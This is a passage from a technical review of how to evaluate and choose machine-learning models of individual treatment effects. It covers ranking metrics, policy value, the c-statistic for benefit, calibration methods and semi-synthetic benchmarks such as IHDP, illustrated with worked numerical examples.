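The most transferable lesson is to choose a model in two steps. Mahajan and colleagues first picked the best model of each type, using a criterion suited to that type, and then compared the winners. This was significantly better than choosing among all candidates at once in about 29% of comparisons and never significantly worse. Averaging several good models instead of using only the winner helped in a further 6%.

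Curth and van der Schaar concluded that no criterion was best under all the conditions they simulated. An analyst with one real dataset cannot know which simulation it resembles, so it is sensible to score the candidate models with several criteria and check whether the same one ranks first each time.

### Who should get treatment first?

If a clinic can treat only a fifth of its patients, knowing which patients would benefit most matters more than knowing the exact size of each benefit. An analyst can test whether a model identifies those patients by sorting the people in a randomised trial by predicted effect and comparing the outcomes of the treated and the untreated among the top 20%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair within any group that the model defines from characteristics recorded before treatment.

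In the table, a model sorts 1,000 people into fifths whose true average effects are +0.30, +0.15, +0.05, 0 and −0.10. The average effect over everyone is +0.08.

| Share treated, highest predicted effect first | Average effect among them | Above the overall average by | Extra recoveries | Extra recoveries if chosen at random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.22 | 60 | 16 | 44 |
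| 40% | 0.225 | 0.145 | 90 | 32 | 58 |
| 60% | 0.167 | 0.087 | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| 80% | 0.125 | 0.045 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The Qini curve comes from marketing research on which customers respond to an advertisement. It plots the extra recoveries against the share treated, and the Qini coefficient summarises how far the curve lies above the line for random choice. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) calls the third column the targeting operator characteristic and defines a rank-weighted average treatment effect as a weighted average of that column over all possible shares. If every share has the same weight, the result mostly reflects how well the model finds the few people who benefit most. If the weight is proportional to the share treated, the result is the Qini coefficient.

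The choice of weights can change which model scores higher. Suppose the average effect is again +0.08. One model finds the 5% of people whose average effect is +0.50 but can't tell the rest apart. A second model splits people into halves with average effects of +0.16 and 0. With equal weights, the first model scores 0.066 and the second 0.055. With Qini weights, they score 0.010 and 0.020. The first model is more useful to a clinic that can treat one patient in twenty, and the second to a clinic that can treat half.

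All these measures use only the order of the predictions, so a model that exaggerates every effect tenfold gets the same score as one that predicts the effects correctly. Calibration describes how well the predicted sizes match the actual ones. The ranking measures are also noisy. In a trial of 1,000 people, the top 20% contains about 100 treated and 100 untreated people, and if about half of them recover, the estimated effect has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14. An estimate of 0.30 would have a range of 0.16 to 0.44.

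### What if doctors followed the model?

A model that recommends treatment whenever the predicted effect is positive defines a policy, and a trial can show the average outcome under that policy. Schuler and colleagues explain why by picturing two trials run side by side. In a trial that treats half its participants, about half receive what the model would have recommended, and the other half receive the opposite. The average outcome of the people whose treatment matched the recommendation estimates the policy's value. If the chance of treatment varies, the analyst weights these people by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received.

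In the two-group trial, a policy based on the correct CATEs treats only group A. The treated people in group A recover 70% of the time and the untreated people in group B recover 90% of the time, so the policy's value is 80%. Treating everyone gives 60%, and treating nobody gives 50%.

The policy does better than treating nobody because it treats people and because it picks the right ones. To isolate the benefit of picking well, the statisticians Imai and Li compare the policy with treating the same number of people at random. Treating a random half would give 55%, which is 25 percentage points less than the policy gives. They call this difference the population average prescriptive effect.

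A policy's value depends only on the sign of each prediction. A model that predicts +0.01 for group A and −0.01 for group B has the same 80% value as one that predicts both effects correctly. But the first model's squared error against the simple pseudo-outcome is 2.19, no better than that of a model that predicts +0.1 for everyone and so recommends treating even the patients the drug harms. An analyst who only needs a yes-or-no decision could therefore reject a perfect policy by judging models on squared error.

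In Schuler and colleagues' simulations, however, choosing a model by its estimated policy value often gave worse policies than choosing by the R-loss. In one simulation, models chosen by the doubly robust value estimate led to an average outcome of 0.14, compared with 0.90 for models chosen by the R-loss. They think this is because a policy's value depends only on a yes-or-no version of each prediction, discarding information that would help tell models apart. They still recommend value estimates for judging the final policy, since these have little bias. That estimate should come from fresh data, because the best score among hundreds of candidates is probably due partly to luck.

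### The c-statistic for benefit

Medical researchers often judge risk models by the c-statistic, which is the same as the AUC when the outcome is yes-or-no. In 2018 van Klaveren and colleagues proposed a version for treatment effects. The analyst pairs each treated patient in a trial with an untreated patient who has similar characteristics or a similar predicted benefit. The pair's observed benefit is the difference between the two outcomes, which is +1, 0 or −1. The c-statistic for benefit is the chance that, of two pairs with different observed benefits, the one with the larger observed benefit also has the larger predicted benefit. Random guessing would give a value of 0.5.

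In the two-group trial, the best possible model scores 0.78. The two patients in a matched pair are different people, so their outcomes are independent. If the score is meant to describe real individual benefits, it assumes that each person's own two outcomes, with and without the drug, are also independent, which the trial cannot test. The same model scores 0.81 if the drug harms as few people in both groups as the trial data allow, and 0.75 if it harms as many as they allow.

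In *Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination*, Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) use a counterexample to prove a more basic fault. The c-statistic for benefit is not a proper score, which means that a worse model can score better on average. In their example, half of the patients have low-grade tumours and half have high-grade tumours, and surgery has these effects.

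| | Harmed | No difference | Helped | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-grade | 25% | 1% | 74% | 0.49 |
| High-grade | 14% | 18% | 68% | 0.54 |

The best predictor predicts a larger benefit for high-grade patients, which is correct on average. But when one patient is drawn at random from each group, the low-grade patient has the larger individual benefit 23.8% of the time and the high-grade patient 22.2% of the time. The best predictor therefore scores 0.491, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This happens because the statistic counts how often one patient benefits more than another and ignores by how much. High-grade patients have the higher average benefit because surgery harms fewer of them, but a pair in which one patient is helped and the other harmed counts the same as a pair in which one is helped and the other unaffected.

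A computer search over possible distributions found that the best predictor could score as low as 0.419. When the search was limited to distributions that could arise if each person's two outcomes were independent, the lowest score was 0.483. So for matched pairs, the best model may score only slightly worse than guessing. Xia and colleagues also showed that scores for the same predictor in the same population could differ by up to 0.25 depending on whether the analyst matched patients by their characteristics or by predicted benefit, though the difference was usually below 0.05.

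### Replacing matched pairs with a model

Matching by predicted benefit also mixes up benefit and prognosis. Two patients can have the same predicted benefit even though one was far more likely to recover without treatment, and the difference between their outcomes then partly reflects that. In *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions*, Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues (2022) drop the matching. They use a model to estimate each patient's chance of a good outcome with and without treatment, and from these chances they calculate the probability that one patient in any pair benefits more than the other. The new statistic adds up this probability over all pairs and takes the share that falls on pairs the tested model ranks correctly. In the two-group trial it is 0.78, the same as with perfect matching.

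In their simulations, the original statistic was slightly too low on average, and a modified version proposed by other researchers was too high. The model-based statistic was almost unbiased in new data, and its typical error was about 0.023, slightly below the original's 0.026.

Removing the matching does not make the statistic proper, and the calculation still assumes that each patient's two potential outcomes are independent given the patient's characteristics. It also needs probabilities from a reference model. If these come from the model under test, the result only shows how well that model would rank patients if it were right. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise fitting a separate model to independent data.

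They applied these measures to a trial that randomised 3,035 stroke patients to the clot-dissolving drug alteplase or to a control group. One logistic regression assumed the same relative effect for everyone. Another let the effect vary with age, severity, delay and brain-scan findings. A causal forest, which averages many decision trees, did so more flexibly. All three predicted outcomes well, with ordinary c-statistics between 0.82 and 0.83. After one correction for testing on the training data, their model-based c-statistics for benefit were only 0.505 for the first regression, 0.536 for the second and 0.531 for the forest.

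For 20% of patients, the two models with varying treatment effects disagreed about whether alteplase would help or harm. Following any of the three models was not significantly better than treating everyone or nobody. Predicting who would recover from a stroke was therefore much easier than predicting whom the drug would help, and the ordinary c-statistics alone would not have shown this.

### Scores that a perfect model would get

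Xia and colleagues recommend a different measure, the concentration of benefit, which is proper and does not depend on how a person's two outcomes are related. It compares two ways of choosing which of two random people to treat. Choosing by coin toss gives the average effect, and choosing the person with the larger CATE gives the average of the larger CATE. The concentration of benefit is 1 minus the ratio of the first average to the second. In the two-group trial the averages are 0.10 and 0.35, so the measure is 0.71. When the average effect is negative, the formula uses the smaller CATE instead.

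When the average effect is zero, the ratio in the concentration of benefit is also zero. The measure then equals 1, which usually indicates perfect discrimination, even if the effects are tiny. For example, it would equal 1 if half of all patients had a CATE of +0.001 and the other half −0.001.

In *Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination* (August 2026), Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues invented 20 populations with known distributions of effects and calculated the scores of a perfect model, one that knows every CATE exactly. The concentration of benefit was 1.000 in eight of the 20. The table shows four of those eight and one of the other 12. Its last column converts their results into extra good outcomes per 1,000 people, compared with treating the same number of people at random.

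| Population | Average effect | Concentration of benefit | C-statistic for benefit | Extra good outcomes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment helps most people on average | +0.267 | 0.312 | 0.649 | 43 |
| Large benefit or large harm for nearly everyone | 0 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 481 |
| Effects widely spread around zero | 0 | 1.000 | 0.719 | 125 |
| Small effects around zero | 0 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 22 |
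| Almost no effect on anyone | 0 | 1.000 | 0.597 | 5 |

The concentration of benefit cannot distinguish a population where using a perfect model would produce 481 extra good outcomes from one where it would produce 5. The c-statistic for benefit mostly rises with the size of the effects, but it ranks the last two populations in the wrong order. In the population with almost no effects, about 98% of people have a good outcome whether or not they receive treatment, so only about 7% of random pairs differ in individual benefit. The statistic is calculated from only those pairs, while the count of extra good outcomes includes everyone.

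Across the 20 populations, a perfect model's c-statistic for benefit ranged from 0.537 to 0.977, so the 0.536 in the stroke trial could come from a poor model, or from a good model of a drug whose effect varies little from patient to patient. Bouvier and colleagues warn that their own values for this statistic would change if a person's two outcomes were not independent given the person's risks, as is likely when a trial compares two doses of the same drug. The extra good outcomes would stay the same, because they depend only on the CATEs.

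## Are predicted effects right on average within subgroups?

A model's predicted effects are calibrated if, among the people for whom it predicts a gain of d, the average gain is d. If a calibrated model predicts that a drug will raise the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points for each of 1,000 people, giving it to all of them should produce about 200 more recoveries than giving it to none. Checking a predicted effect requires both treated and comparable untreated people with the same predicted effect, unlike checking a predicted risk under one action.

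A model whose predictions are right on average across all patients can still do harm if it is miscalibrated. *Orthogonal Causal Calibration* (Whitehouse, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who prescribes a drug whenever a model predicts that it will lower the patient's risk of a heart attack. If the drug actually raises the risk among patients with a predicted 15-point reduction, the doctor harms them by following the model. Flexible models trained on limited data often overstate the size of effects (Xu and Yadlowsky, 2022, *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*), because they fit some chance differences between people as if they were real.

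### Sorting people by predicted effect

The usual check is to split a randomised trial in two, train a model on one half and use it to predict effects in the other half. The analyst then sorts the people in that second half by predicted effect and divides them into groups, such as fifths. Within each group, the average outcome of the treated minus that of the untreated estimates the average effect. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) calls these estimates sorted group average treatment effects, or GATES. They are valid even if the model predicts badly, because the model is used only to sort people.

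Suppose the second half contains 2,000 people.

| Fifth | Average predicted effect | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Second | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Middle | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Fourth | +0.28 | +0.24 |
| Highest | +0.44 | +0.20 |

The predictions and the observed differences both average +0.10, so comparing the averages would not reveal that the model exaggerates the differences between people. A line fitted through the five points has a slope of 0.38, so the real differences are only about 38% as large as the predicted ones. The slope would be 1 if the model got the spread right and 0 if it found no real differences. In the lending experiment in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), the slope was clearly different from 0, so the effect of the payment plan did vary between borrowers.

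The observed differences need not rise steadily from one fifth to the next, and *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) does not assume that they do. Here the difference in each fifth has a 95% margin of error of about 0.10, so the two reversals in the table could easily be due to chance.

The results also depend on how the trial was split. An analyst who tries several splits may unintentionally choose one that supports what they already believed. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure over many random splits, report the median, and adjust the confidence level for the extra uncertainty.

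This comparison is biased in hospital records, as *Group Average Treatment Effects for Observational Studies* (2019) points out. If there is no hidden confounding, the analyst can instead average doubly robust pseudo-outcomes within each fifth.

### Measuring the calibration error

Xu and Yadlowsky define a model's calibration error as the average squared difference between each predicted effect and the true average effect among people with that prediction. The obvious way to estimate it is to use the observed difference in each bin in place of the true average effect. For the five bins above, this gives 0.025, or a typical error of 0.16 after taking the square root.

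This estimate is too high because squaring turns chance variation into apparent error. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.0025 with these five bins. With 50 bins of 40 people, it would score about 0.025, the same as the exaggerating model.

The corrected estimate multiplies two differences for each person. One is the person's own pseudo-outcome minus the prediction, and the other is the average pseudo-outcome of everyone else in the bin minus the prediction. Chance errors are unrelated across people, so they cancel out when the analyst averages the products. Real miscalibration shifts both differences in the same direction, so it remains.

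In simulations of a perfectly calibrated model, whose true calibration error is zero, the obvious estimate averaged 0.223 with 500 people and 0.053 with 4,000. The corrected estimate averaged −0.009 and −0.001. The corrected estimate can still be imprecise. For a model with a true calibration error of about 0.039, equivalent to a typical error of 0.2, its standard error was 0.075 with 500 people and 0.017 with 4,000. A study of 500 people would therefore be too small to distinguish this model from a perfectly calibrated one.

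Xu and Yadlowsky advise against testing whether a model is perfectly calibrated, since a small study will seldom find evidence that it isn't. They recommend choosing the largest tolerable error and testing whether the data rule out a larger one.

They applied the method to an advertising trial, using 320,000 users to train two models and another 320,000 to test them. Adverts produced 1.2 extra conversions per 1,000 users on average. A random forest with treatment as an ordinary input had a typical error of about 2 per 1,000, larger than the average effect. A causal forest had an estimated error of zero, but even with this much data, the confidence interval included typical errors of up to 0.9 per 1,000, three-quarters of the average effect.

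### Causal isotonic calibration

If a model ranks people well but exaggerates the size of their treatment effects, an analyst can correct its predictions without retraining it. *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for doing this.

1. Take a trained model and a fresh set of records.
2. On one part of the records, estimate the propensity score and the average outcomes with and without treatment.
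3. Use these estimates to compute a doubly robust pseudo-outcome for each person in the other part.
4. Sort those people by predicted effect and find the step function that best fits their pseudo-outcomes without ever falling as the predicted effect rises. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.
5. Replace each prediction with the height of its step.

Isotonic regression averages neighbouring values that are out of order. If the observed differences in the table were average pseudo-outcomes, the method would merge the lowest two fifths at −0.01 and the highest two at +0.22, and leave the middle one at +0.10. Because the fitted function never falls, it preserves the model's ranking, apart from new ties. Van der Laan and colleagues cite earlier work on real experiments in which badly calibrated models often still ranked groups correctly.

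They prove that the squared calibration error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of people in step 4, plus a term for mistakes in step 2. Under this bound, eight times as many people would cut the squared error to a quarter and the typical error to half. The rate does not depend on how good the original model was. In a trial, the propensity score is known, so the extra term disappears even if the outcome estimates are wrong. They also prove that, in large samples, the correction makes the predictions at most negligibly worse as estimates of the CATE.

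A version called cross-calibration uses all the data for both training and correction. It repeats the procedure on several splits and takes the median prediction for each person, because averaging calibrated predictions can make them uncalibrated again.

In simulations with a yes-or-no outcome, researchers measured how much the average prediction exceeded the truth for the tenth of people with the highest predictions.

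| Model | 1,000 people, before | 1,000 people, after | 10,000 people, before | 10,000 people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep boosted trees | 0.74 | −0.03 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Random forest | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Lasso regression | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The correction helped most with the flexible models, whose predictions were badly exaggerated. It did not help the lasso, a simple regression that was already well calibrated. In another simulation, with a continuous outcome, the correction improved one tree-based model's overall calibration but worsened it at both extremes. With 10,000 people, the model's error went from 0.03 to −0.10 in the lowest tenth and from 0 to −0.06 in the highest.

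Whitehouse and colleagues show that almost any standard calibration method can replace isotonic regression in step 4. The remaining error is at most the error from step 2 plus the calibration error that would remain if the step 2 estimates were exact.

### Two calibrated models that disagree about everyone

In the two-group trial, a model that predicts +0.1 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, because that is the average effect across everyone. A model that predicts +0.6 for group A and −0.4 for group B is also perfectly calibrated. The two models' predictions differ by 0.5 for every person, and they support opposite treatment decisions for everyone in group B.

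Van der Laan and colleagues split a model's squared error for the CATE into calibration error and distortion, which is their term for how much the true CATE varies among people who receive the same prediction. The model that predicts +0.1 for everyone has a calibration error of 0 and a distortion of 0.25. Isotonic calibration cannot reduce that distortion, because people who had the same prediction before calibration still have the same prediction afterward.

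Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018 in work on fairness. The model must be calibrated within each of many subgroups that the analyst lists, such as women, people over 60 and smokers. These subgroups may overlap.

Suppose the trial also recorded age, and half of each group is under 60. An additive model starts from the overall effect of +0.1, then adds or subtracts 0.5 depending on group and 0.3 depending on age.

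| | Group model | Age model | Additive model | True average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, under 60 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Group A, 60 or over | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Group B, under 60 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Group B, 60 or over | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The group model and the age model are both calibrated overall, but each is miscalibrated within the subgroups that the other uses. Among people under 60, for instance, the group model predicts an average effect of +0.1, but the true average is +0.4.

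The additive model is right on average in group A, in group B, among people under 60 and among older people. This property is called multi-accuracy and is weaker than multicalibration. The additive model is not multicalibrated, because it predicts +0.9 only for people under 60 in group A, whose average effect is +0.8. If the subgroups are the two groups and the two age bands, only the true averages in the last column are multicalibrated.

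*Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024) uses an existing algorithm, MCBoost, to make a trained model multi-accurate. MCBoost fits a regression on held-out data to predict the model's errors from people's characteristics. If the regression finds a pattern, MCBoost adjusts the predictions to correct for it and repeats the process until the remaining errors are below a chosen tolerance.

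### When the mix of patients changes

A model that is right within subgroups can remain right on average at a hospital with a different mix of patients. If 80% of a hospital's patients belong to group B, the average effect there is −0.20. The group model predicts this correctly, while the model that predicts +0.1 for everyone gets the sign wrong. At a hospital with equal numbers from both groups but 80% of patients aged 60 or over, the true average is −0.08. The group model predicts +0.10 there, while the additive model correctly predicts −0.08.

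Kern and colleagues prove a general version of this. A change in the mix of patients amounts to giving some kinds of people more weight and others less. If that pattern of weights is among those the algorithm searched for errors, the average error in the new population stays within twice the tolerance. The analyst does not need to know the new population in advance. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a similar result for multicalibrated predictions of outcomes.

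Both results assume that people with the same characteristics respond the same way in both places, and that the search covered the right patterns. If a hospital's group A patients are all under 60 and its group B patients are all 60 or older, in equal numbers, the additive model predicts an average effect of +0.10, but the true average is 0. Checking groups and ages separately does not protect against a change in which ages occur in which groups.

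In simulations, the correction consistently improved a random-forest model when the new population differed moderately or strongly from the old one. With little training data, the corrected model also beat a causal forest. The advantage shrank as the training data grew.

Kern and colleagues also used the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy in both a trial and a larger observational study. They trained models on the observational records, where unrecorded factors probably influenced who took hormones, then corrected the models with a small sample from the trial. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated average effect on blood pressure. It also brought the CATE estimates closer to the "true" CATEs, but those were themselves estimates from another model, fitted to other trial participants.

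### What small subgroups cost

In a trial that treats half its participants, with recovery rates near 50%, the estimated effect in a subgroup of n people has a standard error of √(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n, so the margin of error is about 2/√n.

| Subgroup in a trial of 10,000 | People | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | ±2 points |
| One person in ten | 1,000 | ±6 points |
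| One person in a hundred | 100 | ±20 points |
| One combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics | about 10 | roughly ±60 points |

A trial would have to be 100 times as large to measure the effect in 1% of its participants as precisely as it measures the overall effect. Comparing the effects in two subgroups takes even more people than measuring the effect in either one with the same precision. For example, the difference between the effects in two halves of a trial has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a difference takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

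Searching for subgroups after seeing the results makes this worse. Suppose a drug raises everybody's chance of recovery by 10 points, and an analyst divides a trial of 1,000 people into 20 subgroups of 50. By chance, the best subgroup will appear to benefit by about 36 points on average, and the worst will appear to be harmed by about 16 points. If the drug had no effect on anyone, the chance of at least one statistically significant result among the 20 would still be 64%.

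Chernozhukov and colleagues counted 189 randomised trials in leading economics journals since 2006, and 76 of them reported effects in at least one subgroup. Medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require researchers to name their subgroups in advance, which prevents them from searching the data for subgroups but wastes data that could reveal unexpected differences. The split-sample method behind GATES lets researchers search for subgroups in one half of the data and test them in the other, though each step then uses fewer people.

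### An audit with heart-attack patients

Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, test calibration without dividing participants into bins. They sort a trial's participants from lowest to highest predicted effect and go through them in order, tracking the gap between the total benefit observed and predicted so far. If the model is calibrated, the gap behaves like a random walk around zero, so a large departure from zero is evidence of miscalibration. In their simulations, the test had good power with 10,000 people, detected only pronounced miscalibration with 2,500 and had little power with 500.

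They applied it to GUSTO-I, a trial comparing the clot-dissolving drugs streptokinase and TPA after a heart attack. They built a model on 13,342 patients outside the US and tested it on 17,168 US patients, among whom TPA lowered the 30-day death rate by 1.2 percentage points more than streptokinase. The model's predictions were about 0.45 percentage points too low on average, and the evidence against calibration was borderline (p = 0.06). When they tested the same model on a tenth of the US patients, the p-value was at least 0.4, although the estimated error was larger. The p-value was high because the sample was small, so it was not evidence that the model was accurate.

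A model built on a tenth of the non-US patients was miscalibrated in both test samples (p < 0.0001). It overestimated the benefit for patients with high predicted benefits and underestimated it for those with low predicted benefits.

The models allowed the benefit of TPA to vary with sex and age, but Sadatsafavi and colleagues report calibration only for all patients together. They suggest extending the test by sorting people by age instead of by predicted effect. This would need a lot of data. With a death rate of 6.7%, an estimate from a tenth of the US patients would have a margin of error of at least 2.4 percentage points, twice the average benefit.

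### Which group should a patient go by?

A patient aged 60 or over in group A belongs to several groups with different average effects: +0.1 among everyone, +0.6 in group A, −0.2 among people aged 60 or over, and +0.4 among people aged 60 or over in group A. All four averages are correct, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. Defining the group by every known fact about the patient doesn't solve the problem, because soon nobody else in the data matches.

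The problem also affects ordinary risks. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of Angelina Jolie, who wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, though the risk differs from woman to woman. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) treats a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks. Outcomes cannot fully reveal those individual risks, because someone with a 30% risk either reoffends or doesn't.

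Dawid examines two approaches to individual risk. The first tries to derive an individual's risk from group frequencies, which he concludes cannot be done in an entirely satisfactory way. The second starts from individual risks and requires them to agree with group frequencies, as calibration does. This leads to essentially unique values, but only relative to a specified body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. He still thinks individual risk can be a useful concept in practice.

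*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that two analysts with the same data need not keep disagreeing. If their models differ substantially for many people, the analysts can find a large group for which the models predict different averages. Measuring the group's real average then proves at least one model wrong. Each correction reduces a model's squared error by at least a minimum amount, so the process soon ends with two models that nearly agree about almost everyone.

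These steps were written for probabilities of outcomes, but they also work for average effects measured in a large trial. In group A, the group model in the table predicts an average effect of +0.6 and the age model predicts +0.1. The trial average is +0.6, so the analyst raises the age model's predictions by 0.5 in group A and lowers them by 0.5 in group B. The age model now matches the additive model. For people under 60, it predicts an average effect of +0.4, while the group model predicts +0.1. The trial average is +0.4, so the analyst raises the group model's predictions by 0.3 for people under 60 and lowers them by 0.3 for older people.

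Both models now match the additive model, so they agree about everyone, but all their predictions are off by 0.1. Their squared errors have fallen from 0.10 and 0.26 to 0.01. The process stopped because it checks for errors only where the models disagree.

Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement, not truth. In their example, every day might have a 50% chance of rain, or God might have chosen half of all days at random, before time began, and made rain certain on those days. Past weather records could never distinguish the two cases.

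The amount of data needed does not depend on how complex the models are. Reaching agreement on all but 1% of people takes not much more data than measuring the average in a single group containing 1% of people. For effects, that is still a lot of data, since a trial of 10,000 people measures the effect in such a group only to within about 20 percentage points.

Roth and colleagues imagine one of the people who remain in the 1%, Kasey, about whom two equally good models still disagree. They suggest referring cases like his to a panel of experts, or using whichever prediction is more favourable to the person, which is practical because few people are in his position.

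## What do tests with simulated counterfactuals show?

In a simulation, researchers write the equations that produce each person's outcomes with and without treatment, so they can compare every prediction with the true outcome. Most machine-learning papers that propose new ways to estimate treatment effects rely on such tests. But the results depend on the equations, and a small change to them can reverse the ranking of methods.

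### Real people, invented outcomes

A semi-synthetic benchmark keeps the recorded characteristics of real people and replaces their outcomes with simulated ones. The best known is IHDP, which uses data on children from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of specialist child care for premature babies with low birth weight. To imitate records in which treatment is not random, its creator, Jennifer Hill, removed the treated children of nonwhite mothers. That left 747 children, 139 of them treated, each with 25 recorded characteristics.

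The simulation gives each child a score s, a weighted sum of the child's characteristics with random weights, most of them zero. Apart from a fixed offset, the average outcome is e^s without treatment and s plus a constant with treatment. Each run sets the constant so that the average effect among treated children is 4. The table uses a constant of 5.

| Score s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
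| Untreated outcome | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 54.6 |
| Treated outcome | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Effect | +4 | +3.3 | −0.4 | −12.1 | −45.6 |

Because the effects are known, researchers can calculate a model's error directly. The usual measure is called precision in estimating heterogeneous effects, or PEHE, although it measures error and lower is better:

PEHE = √(average of (predicted effect − true CATE)²).

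In the two-group trial, the model that predicts +0.1 for everyone has a PEHE of 0.5. A model with a PEHE of 0 would predict every CATE correctly but could still be wrong about any one person's effect.

Alaa and van der Schaar used the ACIC 2016 competition benchmark. The characteristics of its subjects come from a real study, the Collaborative Perinatal Project, but researchers designed the outcomes and the rule for who gets treated (*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, 2026). *SurvHTE-Bench* (2026) takes the same approach to survival times, using 23 characteristics from an HIV trial.

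The Twins benchmark relies less on simulation, because it again uses one twin's outcome as the other's counterfactual. The treatment is being the heavier twin and the outcome is death in the first year, so the "true effect" for a pair is −1, 0 or +1, which no model that predicts averages can match. All 19 methods that Panagopoulos tested on Twins had a PEHE of 0.32 or 0.33, so their ranking on this benchmark means very little.

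### A benchmark that suits one kind of method

TARNet, a neural network with shared layers and a separate branch for each action, had a reported average PEHE of 0.88 on the IHDP benchmark, against 3.8 for a causal forest. In *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021) found that several features of the benchmark itself contributed to this gap.

Both outcomes in IHDP depend on the same score, which suits TARNet's shared layers. The untreated outcome also rises very steeply at high scores. Forests predict by averaging over similar children, so they do badly for the few at the top of the curve. A causal forest estimates the effect directly, which helps when the effect follows a simpler pattern than the outcomes. This doesn't help in IHDP, because the effect includes the steep curve.

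Averaging over runs makes the gap look larger. Because the weights are random, the standard deviation of the effect across children ranged from 0.04 to 51.5 over 100 runs. Forests did better than neural networks in runs with little variation, but the extreme runs dominate the average. A method with an error of 0.5 in 99 runs and 60 in the other averages 1.1, which is worse than a method with an error of 1 in every run. The extreme runs are also the least realistic, because in them child care does enormous harm to some children, while the real trial found a benefit.

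Curth and colleagues then added the untreated outcome to the treated outcome, which would change the effects in the table to +5, +6, +7, +8 and +9. With this one change, the causal forest did best throughout, and neural networks had no clear advantage. The researchers found similar built-in advantages in part of ACIC 2016.

A benchmark can also influence which methods researchers develop. In IHDP, every characteristic that matters influences both the untreated outcome and the treatment effect, so a method designed to separate characteristics that predict the outcome from those that predict who benefits has no advantage. Researchers who need a good IHDP score therefore have little reason to develop such a method, even though doctors need that distinction.

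### Does the best PEHE pick the best method?

Panagopoulos compared PEHE with measures that an analyst could calculate without knowing the true effects. The study covers 117 datasets. Five are real, and 112 are semi-synthetic: 100 versions of IHDP, ten of ACIC 2016, Twins, and a simulated version of Criteo, a large advertising dataset.

Fifteen of the 19 methods combine a general recipe with a prediction model, which is either a regression, a small neural network or XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees. There are five recipes:

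- The S-learner fits one outcome model with treatment as an input.
- The T-learner fits a separate outcome model for each action.
- The X-learner uses such models to fill in each person's missing outcome, then models the resulting effects.
- The R-learner minimises the R-loss.
- The DR-learner predicts doubly robust pseudo-outcomes.

The remaining methods are a causal forest, TARNet and two neural networks related to it, CFR and DragonNet.

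Panagopoulos scored the methods with three families of metrics. Counterfactual metrics, such as PEHE and the true value of the policy that a model recommends, require the simulated truth. Outcome metrics use recorded outcomes. Ranking metrics, such as the Qini score, measure how well a model prioritizes people for treatment. For the methods that scored best on two counterfactual metrics, the table shows their ranks on the other metrics, averaged over IHDP, ACIC 2016 and Twins.

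| Observable metric | Rank of the method with the best PEHE (DragonNet) | Rank of the method with the best policy value (X-learner with XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect among the top 20% | 13 | 8.3 |
| Qini score | 12.3 | 6.7 |
| Rank-weighted average treatment effect | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| Prediction of recorded outcomes | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Error in the average effect | 7 | 8.3 |

Picking one of 19 methods at random would give an average rank of 10. Choosing by PEHE was therefore no better than chance on any of the ranking metrics. Panagopoulos concludes that researchers should not treat PEHE as a gold standard.

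The problem may not be this bad. DragonNet won largely because of its result on IHDP, where its PEHE was 0.65 and the next best was 1.74. Yet the policy based on its predictions had an average outcome of only 10.4, compared with 17.1 for the best method. These figures are incompatible, because a wrong recommendation lowers a person's outcome by no more than the model's error for that person. A PEHE of 0.65 therefore implies an average outcome of at least 16.5. DragonNet's scores probably come from different simulation runs or a different scale. Without DragonNet, XGBoost methods would have had the best PEHE on both IHDP and ACIC 2016, and the X-learner version has much better ranks in the last column.

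The ranking metrics also have weaknesses. An IHDP test set holds about 75 children, so the top 20% contains about 15, of whom about three received treatment. The metrics compare treated and untreated people without adjusting for why some people got treatment, which matters in IHDP and ACIC 2016. When PEHE and a ranking metric disagree in a simulation, the ranking metric may be wrong, since PEHE uses the true effects.

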